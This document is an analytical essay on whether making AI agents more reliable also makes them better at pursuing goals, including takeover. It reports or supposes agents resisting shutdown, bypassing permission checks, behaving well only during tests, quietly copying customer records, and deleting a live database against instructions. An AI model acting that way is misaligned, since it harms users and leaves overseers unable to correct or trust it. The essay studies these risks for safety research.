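# Does making AI agents more reliable bring dangerous goal-directed agents closer?

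## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, usually with software tools, to complete a task. Companies use agents to write programs, search records and handle correspondence, but a common complaint is that they are erratic. An agent may do a job well one day, fail at the same job the next, and report both as finished. Engineers put a lot of work into making agents more reliable. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI fear that this work will also make agents able to pursue a goal steadily for weeks, including a goal nobody wanted them to have. They most fear takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. Others answer that reliable agents are easier to test and supervise, and that erratic ones are already dangerous. Researchers who worry about takeover therefore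 disagree about whether to work on reliability at all.

### A two-day job

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing system from an old database to a new one, a job that would take a skilled programmer about two days. The agent reads the code, writes a plan and converts the first dozen parts of the system correctly. Then a test fails because the old database holds dates in two formats. The agent tries a fix that doesn't work, then finds one that does. Some hours later, the same failure appears in a different part. By then, the record of the first failure is no longer in the text that the underlying model can process at once, and the agent goes back to the fix that didn't work and tries it four more times. Then it converts a part it had already converted, breaks it, and finishes by reporting that the migration is impossible.

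Leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to an update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But an agent that only sometimes finishes such a job is still far from doing it whenever the company needs it.

An engineer reading the log of the failed run would see fairly quickly what to fix. A file outside the model could hold the plan and a list of every fix so far, and the agent could reread it before each step. A test could run after every change, with a saved version to restore if needed. The developer could also train the model on long tasks full of obstacles and reward it for finding another way to finish. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* includes persistence and adaptability among the skills that long tasks depend on, and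 this training would aim to improve both.

None of these repairs is specific to billing. Suppose the first line of the plan had been to copy the customers' records to an outside server without the operators noticing. The file would still keep the agent on course, the tests would show whether each copy had worked, and the training on obstacles would help when an access control blocked the way. Before the repairs, the agent would probably have got stuck halfway and left a mess for somebody to find. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026), a post that leans towards teaching language models to catch their own mistakes, acknowledges that the same skills make a misaligned system, one with aims that its makers did not intend, "more competently misaligned".

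The harmful line could have got into the plan in two ways. A thief might have typed it, which would make copying the records an assigned goal, one that an agent pursues because a user asked for it. Or the agent might have added it because it tries to obtain data in whatever job it has. Obtaining data would then be a held goal, one that an agent pursues across tasks, whoever is asking. Most fear of takeover concerns held goals, though a person could also assign an agent a catastrophic goal.

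### The terms

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Task reliability is how dependably it completes the tasks that people give it. An agent that completes a billing migration in one attempt out of ten has the capability but little reliability. Error recovery means noticing a mistake or setback and still completing the task. It is one way to make an agent more reliable, even if the agent makes mistakes as often as before.

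An agent's ability to do long tasks is usually measured by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-day time horizon therefore refers to two days of human work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense, such as the billing migration, is more like debugging a complex system than doing a thousand one-hour sums. Each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

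Goal-directedness is the tendency to keep steering towards the same outcome when circumstances change. It describes outward behaviour and comes in degrees. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) illustrates it with chess in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. A program that wins however its opponent moves reliably steers the board towards checkmate, and in that limited sense it "wants" checkmate, whatever goes on inside it.

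An agent's mistakes can also have a direction or lack one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by error incoherence, the share of an AI's error that comes from variation between runs and not from a repeated bias:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right estimate for a job is 10 hours. An agent that answers 12 every time has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4 and its error incoherence is 0. Another agent answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average is right and its variance is 4, so its error is also 4, but its error incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues compare scattered failures to industrial accidents, and repeated failures to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Because error incoherence is the share of error due to variance, it can rise while the total error falls.

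### Four things that "unreliable" can mean

People who call an agent unreliable may be complaining about any of four faults, and the billing job could show them all.

Some failures are random slips. The company gives the same agent the same instructions ten times, and four of the runs fail, each in a different place. The agent lacks consistency, which is how similar its results and actions are when it repeats a task. An agent that fails on the date formats every time is perfectly consistent, even though it never succeeds.

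The agent is also sensitive to wording. It succeeds when asked to "migrate the billing data" but fails when asked to "move the invoices across", although a programmer would treat the two as the same job.

An agent may also not know when it is wrong. For example, it may report with 95% confidence that a migration is complete when a tenth of the invoices are missing. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, it gets about 80% of the jobs it is 80% sure about right. Poor calibration is close to what people call slop, AI output that looks convincing but is wrong or empty. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) describes asking language models for mathematical proofs and getting arguments that look plausible at first glance but assume what they are supposed to prove in one of their steps.

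Finally, the agent may break limits, for example by deleting a table in the live database when the company told it to work only on a copy. Compliance is how dependably an agent stays within its instructions and permissions. An agent can be very good at finishing jobs and still be bad at compliance, since deleting the table may be the quickest way to finish.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability in much the same way and measures the parts separately. The division matters because reducing an agent's random slips might help it complete a harmful project, while making it stay within its limits more reliably would seem to do the opposite.

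### The worry as four premises

Premise 1 is that reliability work makes agents more capable of completing long tasks. The case for it is partly arithmetic. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot undo mistakes will finish a 2,000-step job about once in 500 million attempts. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish about one attempt in seven, even though nobody has taught it a new skill. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, and real ones may well not be. The premise would be wrong if developers could make agents markedly more consistent or better calibrated without increasing their time horizon.

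Premise 2 is that this capability brings goal-directedness with it. Soares argues that any long plan keeps running into obstacles, so an agent that reaches a distant outcome must be able to turn back towards it after each one. For assigned goals this is nearly true by definition, as Soares himself acknowledges. He also claims that the target an agent ends up steering towards need not be the one its makers trained it on or its user asked for, and admits he offers even less argument for this. If he is right, an attempt to shut the agent down is another obstacle to its target. Takeover by an agent that nobody asked to take over depends on this second claim. The claim would be doubtful if agents turned out to finish long jobs with many obstacles and then drop the goal, stop when a user tells them to, and show no common aim from one task to the next.

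According to premise 3, unreliability now holds back agents that would otherwise be dangerous. Hägele and colleagues point out that the familiar scenario of an AI seizing power assumes a system that has the wrong objective and also stays coherent over a long horizon. One reviewer of Soares's post noticed that investors complain that language models do not seem to try hard at long-range goals of their own, while people worried about AI take comfort in this. For the premise to hold, some present agents must have harmful aims or harmful users, and they must be stopped by their own erratic failures rather than by, say, a lack of access or other people's security. The premise fails if agents hold no harmful goals, because unreliability then has nothing to restrain. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes roughly this view of much current misbehaviour, attributing it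 to a jumble of motives for appearing to succeed rather than to a coherent misaligned goal. The premise also fails if agents already complete long harmful projects despite their slips, because unreliability is then largely no longer restraining them and making them more reliable would add little danger.

Premise 4 is that the gains in prediction and supervision do not make up for the added danger. Someone could accept the earlier premises and still favour reliability work because they think it helps overseers more than it helps a wayward agent. Overseers would have to gain a lot. Suppose that an erratic agent would complete 10% of the harmful projects it starts if nobody intervened, and that supervisors catch half of them, so that 5% succeed. If repairs raise the 10% to 80%, supervisors must catch about 94% to keep the success rate at 5%. These figures are invented, and reliable agents might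 start fewer harmful projects. Showing that supervision improves by more than the actual break-even amount would refute the premise.

### The opposing case

The other side's first premise is that erratic agents already do harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Demski, building on an argument by John Wentworth, argues that unreliability could also lead to catastrophe. AI companies expect to use AI to help make later and stronger systems safe. If the assistants produce slop and the researchers believe it, the companies may think they have solved the problem and build something uncontrollable. The premise would be weaker if the record showed that slips did only small and reversible damage, while the serious cases came from agents competently pursuing the wrong thing.

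A second claim is that people can test reliable agents and set bounds on them. After running fifty trials of a consistent agent in a closed environment, an operator can predict the fifty-first fairly well and use that to decide which permissions to grant. An erratic agent might pass the same trials by luck. But if agents commonly behave well only during tests, consistent results are much weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

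The last premise is that developers will fix the faults anyway, because customers pay for agents that work. OpenAI used repeatability as a selling point when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it advertised the share of questions in one test that the model answered correctly on all five attempts. Faults that companies leave alone for years would count against this premise, as would repairs that they took from outside safety researchers and would not have found soon by themselves.

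### What "hastens" means

Whether a piece of reliability work hastens takeover depends on what would have happened without it. If a researcher publishes a repair that companies would have found six months later, the work can bring dangerous agents forward by six months at most, and by less if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would have delayed them anyway. The companies' commercial incentive to find such repairs therefore matters a great deal to the argument. But a commenter on Demski's post observed that if the repair is coming regardless, so are its benefits, and a researcher might as well work on something else.

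In another exchange under the same post, one participant imagines work that brings forward the capabilities useful for safety research by three days and the dangerous ones by one, which leaves more time to prepare. The other thinks the ratio is one to one. He believes the main thing AI still lacks to become dangerous is the ability to form correct understandings of complicated domains, and that reducing slop means giving it that ability.

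Demski does not accept days as the right unit. He compares the AI companies to an incautious teenager who is always running near cliffs, and asks whether to give him magic shoes that make him faster and also improve his reactions and judgement. With the shoes he may reach a cliff sooner, but he may also be more likely to stop at the edge. Reliability work could similarly bring forward the date of dangerous agents and lower the chance that they ever take over, so anyone asking whether it brings takeover "closer" has to say whether they mean the date or the chance.

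## Does making an agent more reliable also make it more capable?

Premise 1 holds that reliability work makes agents more capable of completing long tasks. On tasks that last a few minutes, reliability and capability are fairly easy to tell apart, and models have become much better at some tasks while barely getting more consistent. The two are harder to tell apart on a job of several hundred steps, because even a rare error has hundreds of chances to occur.

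### Reliability on short tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two sets of tasks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the group set to zero the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words. The remaining differences between runs came from subtler causes, such as rounding errors that vary with server load.

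The group scored the runs on twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness (three) | How much success drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Already high for tool failures and formats, uneven for rewording |
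| Predictability (three) | Calibration, how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Better calibration, but better separation only on τ-bench |
| Safety (two) | Compliance, and how much harm the violations do | Markedly fewer violations |

To measure how consistent an agent's results are, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of runs of a task that succeed, and average this score over all tasks:

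outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the result is the same every time. Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can therefore get very different scores. One that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04.

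Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably, though from a poor start. On τ-bench the models were still badly overconfident, and for most of them, stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had got right.

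The parts of reliability can evidently change separately, so developers can improve some without improving the others. But the consistency results are not evidence that stronger models are less dependable.

When an agent's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.36 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that some models become more consistent on GAIA's harder questions because they keep failing them.

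Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability makes reliability redundant only when an agent is perfectly accurate. Present agents are far from that, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and avoid giving them to the agent, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

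Their own formula suggests that the objection starts to matter some way short of perfect accuracy. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy this minimum is only 0.04, so consistency could still take almost any value. At 90% accuracy the minimum is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. Very accurate agents therefore have to be consistent, though not necessarily compliant, and an agent can be consistent without being accurate.

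In the same reply, the group says it is confident that evaluating reliability will help accelerate model development, because developers must understand where and why agents fail before they can build more capable ones. The group offers this as a reason to evaluate reliability, but someone worried about takeover could cite it in support of premise 1.

The study used one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) for each benchmark, and a language model judged the violations. A bigger limitation for premise 1 is that existing benchmarks use episodes lasting minutes, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply this definition directly, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure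 for an agent or what its normal conditions are. But the definition includes a period of time, and when that period is long, reliability is hard to separate from the ability to do long tasks.

### How errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how far an agent can get if it completes each step correctly with probability p. They assume that p never changes, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that the agent never corrects itself, so one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H. To find the length of task that it completes with success rate s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

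p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. The second agent can do jobs ten times as long, though testing both on single steps would hardly show the difference.

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, however low the error rate already is. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles it, and so does raising p from 99.5% to 99.75%. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can finish keeps growing as fast as ever, which is the illusion in the title.

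Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon just as sharply. The agent with 99% step accuracy can do 69 steps if it has to succeed half the time, about 22 if it has to succeed 80% of the time, and only one if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

The formula leaves out error recovery, which is easy to add. If an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes, then

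effective step accuracy = 1 − e(1 − r)

Suppose the agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine mistakes in ten. Its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its horizon is again about 693 steps. An agent that got 10% of its steps wrong but repaired 99 mistakes in 100 would have the same horizon. These figures are a little optimistic, since repairs take extra steps and some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

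An agent that slips less often and repairs more of its slips can therefore complete longer tasks, whether or not anyone wants that. Other reliability work has a less direct effect. Better calibration raises r if the agent rechecks the steps it doubts, but if it stops to ask a person instead, it gets no further on its own. Sensitivity to wording probably matters most when the agent first reads its instructions, so its effect shouldn't compound over hundreds of steps. Compliance doesn't appear in the formula, and strict limits might even shorten the horizon by ruling out the quickest way to finish.

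The kind of task also affects success. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of 10,664 agent runs, it seemed to matter almost as much as the choice of model. Success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, much as the formula predicts. Among three kinds of task that fed the model a stream of steps, the fall was steepest in cipher, where one misapplied edit spoils everything after it, however well the model reasons from then on.

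### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Step accuracy may not stay constant in practice, so Sinha and colleagues tested this. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be a failure to carry out a simple procedure.

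The first tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which were told to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. This is evidence for premise 1, because the larger models were better at repeating what nearly all the models could do once, without using extra knowledge of the task.

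Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause might have been the growing length of the text or the influence of the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of previous turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When every previous answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and making models larger didn't solve the problem.

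The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The billing agent that kept returning to a failed fix may have had a similar problem. The researchers also examined failed runs from more realistic benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to identify wrong steps objectively in such tasks.

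The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before they answer. On turn 100, these versions were about as accurate when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Qwen3's developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may weaken the habit of continuing whatever pattern is in the text. The record also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and this omission may have helped the models treat each turn afresh.

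Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't fix self-conditioning. Asking them to recheck their running total helped the Gemma3 models for a while, but they wrote so much that they filled their context windows. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the process. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, but this only suits tasks that don't depend on older turns.

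Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers, while R1, a reasoning model from the same company, managed more than 100. GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If the compounding formula applied, this would require about 99.99% accuracy per step.

Companies train models to reason mainly so that they can solve hard problems, but this training has also made them carry out tasks more reliably. So work on capability can improve reliability, as well as the reverse. It would be difficult for a developer to improve a model's reasoning without also making it able to complete longer tasks.

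### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same arithmetic to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, its half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

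This model predicts how much shorter the horizon becomes at a higher success rate:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted value given how noisy the data were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which an agent must get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

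Other figures fit the half-life model less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's main paper on its method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas a constant chance of failure would make them about three times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The half-life model would then predict an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent does worse on fairly short tasks than its half-life suggests or, equivalently, better on long tasks than its record on short ones suggests.

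One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour has found an approach that works. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord came round to this view in February 2026. If he is right, agents are more likely to complete long projects than the compounding formula implies, which would make takeover a somewhat more pressing worry.

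But the same gap would appear if some tasks were simply harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest, so its chance of failing per minute stays constant within each task. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is just under four hours and its 80% horizon is about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The average success rate drops quickly at first because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short. It then falls slowly because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks when they are several hours long. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that curves like METR's can't rule it out, however precisely anyone measures them.

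Running the same task several times can help show whether an agent's chance of failing changes as the task goes on. If that chance is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a similar two-hour task, since both require two hours without failure. This holds even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the chance of failure falls during a task, the two-hour run should succeed more often than the pair, because its second hour is safer than its first, and if the chance rises, it should succeed less often.

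Zhao applied this comparison to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence that the chance of failure falls for any model. It seemed to rise for five leading models in METR's older data, but the newer data were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed by watching people do them, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that long and short tasks have a similar mix of easy and hard ones. Even a real rise might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, which Zhao checked, so the rise is tentative. The argument that METR's curve can't show what happens within a task is better supported.

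Differences between tasks account for some of the gap. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If engineers removed every random slip from the tasks that GPT-5 sometimes completes and sometimes fails, its success rate at that length would rise from about a half to two thirds. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the tenfold increase in the formula. For the tasks it always fails, GPT-5 may lack a skill or an idea that greater consistency wouldn't supply. But METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 5% chance of success will fail all six about three times in four. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 never completes may therefore just have too many steps for an agent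 that slips as often as it does. Fewer slips would help with those tasks, but nobody knows how many there are.

### What has made METR's horizons longer

METR's explanation for the growth in time horizons favours premise 1. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says the growth seems to be due primarily to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. METR's researchers read only 63 failed runs, 31 by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by another model, and found that models had become much more likely to adapt after a mistake and less likely to repeat an action that hadn't worked.

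METR and the Princeton group measure different things, which is why METR can credit reliability for rapid progress while the Princeton group found little improvement in it. METR's horizon gets longer whenever an agent succeeds more often, including when it goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time. The Princeton score for outcome consistency would fall from 1 to 0 over the same change. Premise 1 is well supported if reliability means making fewer lasting mistakes, but poorly supported if it means getting the same result each time. The evidence is thinner for calibration and compliance. Both improved while horizons were growing, but models were changing in many other ways too. A better test would be to train one copy of a model to be better calibrated, leave another copy alone, and compare their time horizons.

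Horizons at different success rates have grown at about the same pace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. So agents have tended to become dependable at tasks of a given length some time after first succeeding at half of them. If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon and both double every seven months, the 80% horizon takes 14 months to reach the current 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is nearly eleven times its 80% horizon, this would take about two years. Agents might be able to do tasks of a given length for roughly that long before they can be trusted to, even if outside researchers contributed nothing to reliability.

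Nobody has good measurements at the success rates a company would want before leaving an agent alone with its billing system. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating from the other figures gives unreliable estimates. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 50% horizon would imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The kind of curve METR fits, drawn through the 50% and 80% figures, gives about seven seconds.

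Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The horizon of a working week in its later update is well beyond that limit, so the exact figure matters less than the direction of the trend. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks may therefore have a much shorter one on a project that involves other people and has no tests for detecting mistakes.

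## Does skill at long tasks make an agent goal-directed?

Agents that make fewer lasting mistakes can complete longer tasks. Premise 2 is that this skill brings goal-directedness with it, which involves two claims. The first is that agents skilled at long tasks steadily pursue the goals they are assigned, and both theory and experiments support this fairly well. The second is that such agents also come to hold goals, which they would keep pursuing after the job ended or the user changed their mind. The evidence for the second claim is thin, partly because few experiments test it.

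### Why recovering from errors looks like wanting

Soares illustrates what he means by "wanting" with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender ejected the oranges someone had put in it, made its way to the pantry, filled up on apples and found a socket, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

Error recovery also means getting back to an outcome after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent in the billing job has nothing but a list of steps. It runs the fourteenth, which converts the invoices, and goes on to the fifteenth whether or not the invoices came out right. To recover from a bad conversion, it needs more than the list:

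1. It needs a description of the result that doesn't depend on the steps, such as "every invoice is in the new database with the correct date".
2. It has to compare the database with that description and notice the difference.
3. It has to choose a step that wasn't in the plan because it expects that step to reduce the difference.
4. After the detour, it has to return to the same description, and not to whatever it happened to be doing last.

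An agent that can handle a problem with date formats but not a full disk is goal-directed to a small degree. As it learns to handle more kinds of setback, its next step will become harder to predict from the plan, and the final result will become easier to predict from the target. So Soares seems to be right about assigned goals.

A little evidence suggests that adaptability and practical skill go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of r = 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, and their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The result is preliminary, and the correlation could also be high just because some agents are better at everything.

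The four requirements don't specify where the description of the result must be stored or how long it must last. In the repaired billing system, it might be in the plan file. At each step, the software around the model gives it the plan and the latest failure and prompts it for the next step. The model could finish a two-day migration this way without keeping any goal of its own between requests. If the company edits the file, the agent steers toward a different result, and if the company deletes the file, the agent stops steering toward any result.

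Soares could reply, correctly, that the model, file and software together still want the migration in his sense. But this kind of wanting would be fairly safe, because the operators could read the target and change it. His argument about obstacles doesn't show whether more capable agents will keep their targets where people can find them.

### When a person is the obstacle

Soares supports his second claim, that the agent's target may not be the one its developers chose, with the example of human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and pursuing these happened to go along with having descendants. An alien watching them might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the invention of birth control showed that they were not. An agent that developers reward for finishing tasks could similarly acquire a mix of aims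 that merely went along with reward during training, and shutting it down would then interfere with those aims.

People can also become obstacles to an assigned goal. Suppose that halfway through the data move, the company tells the billing agent to stop. If the agent's goal is to get the data moved, the message is an obstacle, and the skills it used to handle the date formats could help it get around the operator. If its goal is to do what the company currently wants, the message changes what that goal requires, so the operator isn't an obstacle. The two agents might behave identically until the message arrives.

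The details of training for error recovery therefore matter. Some obstacles in a training task may be permission checks. If developers reward the agent for finishing by any route, including one that avoids a check, they teach it to treat limits set by people as faults to work around, like a full disk. They could instead give no reward for runs that avoid a check, or reward the agent for stopping to ask. An agent trained this way might be just as persistent when the obstacle is a software fault.

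A reviewer of Soares's post lists three ways in which an agent could be good at long tasks without turning on people:

- It could want to reach a distant goal and also want to act with integrity, as people can, and the second want could win when the two conflict.
- Developers could build its wants so that they don't make treachery attractive in unfamiliar situations. The reviewer thinks this is sound in principle but refers to an earlier post of his own that doubts whether it is practical.
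- People could avoid building agents that pursue distant goals on their own, for instance by keeping a person in the loop, despite the economic pressure to build them.

The first is the most relevant to reliability work, because better compliance would be one way to strengthen the second want. The third looks harder to rely on now that agents can finish work that would take a person a week.

An agent that resisted a stop message to finish a billing migration could do real damage, but it would have no reason to continue once the data had moved. If its assigned goal had no natural end, such as keeping a company's prices below those of every competitor, it would always have a reason to continue. The takeover argument usually relies on goals that the agent itself holds, but a badly chosen assignment could partly take their place. The agent would still have to put completing the assignment above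 obeying the person who gave it.

### What the coherence theorems prove

An older argument that competence leads to goal-directedness is based on mathematics. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't choose this way can end up worse off, by its own standards, than it had to be, and sufficiently advanced agents will avoid this by maximising expected utility. People who make this argument usually add that such agents are likely to gather resources and resist being shut down. If the argument were sound, making agents more competent would by itself push them towards dangerous goals.

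Rohin Shah's objection is that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour at all. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a recipe for a utility function that fits whatever an agent does. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

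A utility function can give an agent a point for every step at which it acts as it actually does, so that any other behaviour would score lower. A robot that only twitches in a fixed pattern therefore maximises a utility function, though nobody would expect it to seize power. An agent is dangerous because it cares about certain outcomes in the world, and the theorems don't show that it must. Shah directs this objection only at the idea that intelligence implies goal-directedness. He treats the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument.

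Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the older argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written under the name EJT, he reviews the theorems people cite and finds none proving that agents risk avoidable losses unless they maximise expected utility. The best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It has nothing to do with losses. Connecting the two requires a separate argument that an agent which breaks one of the conditions can be led into a bad series of trades.

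Thornley focuses on completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

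An agent with gaps in its preferences could lose money through a series of trades, but it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between these and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. It could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing without ever going against a preference. Under the policy, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up the egg with the dollar, which is better than the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences aren't circular, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

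An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. The gaps in its preferences most relevant to takeover would concern being stopped. An agent might prefer a complete migration to a partial one but have no preference between carrying on and being switched off, so it wouldn't resist shutdown to get a slightly better migration. Thornley's argument allows for such an agent but doesn't show that training would produce one.

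Shah's claim that every agent maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents maximise none, because they assign utility to different things. Shah assigns it to the agent's actions given everything that came before, so some utility function fits any behaviour. Thornley is discussing fixed preferences between gambles, and an agent's preferences can fail the conditions for maximising utility. On either reading, competence alone doesn't prove that an agent will have a dangerous goal.

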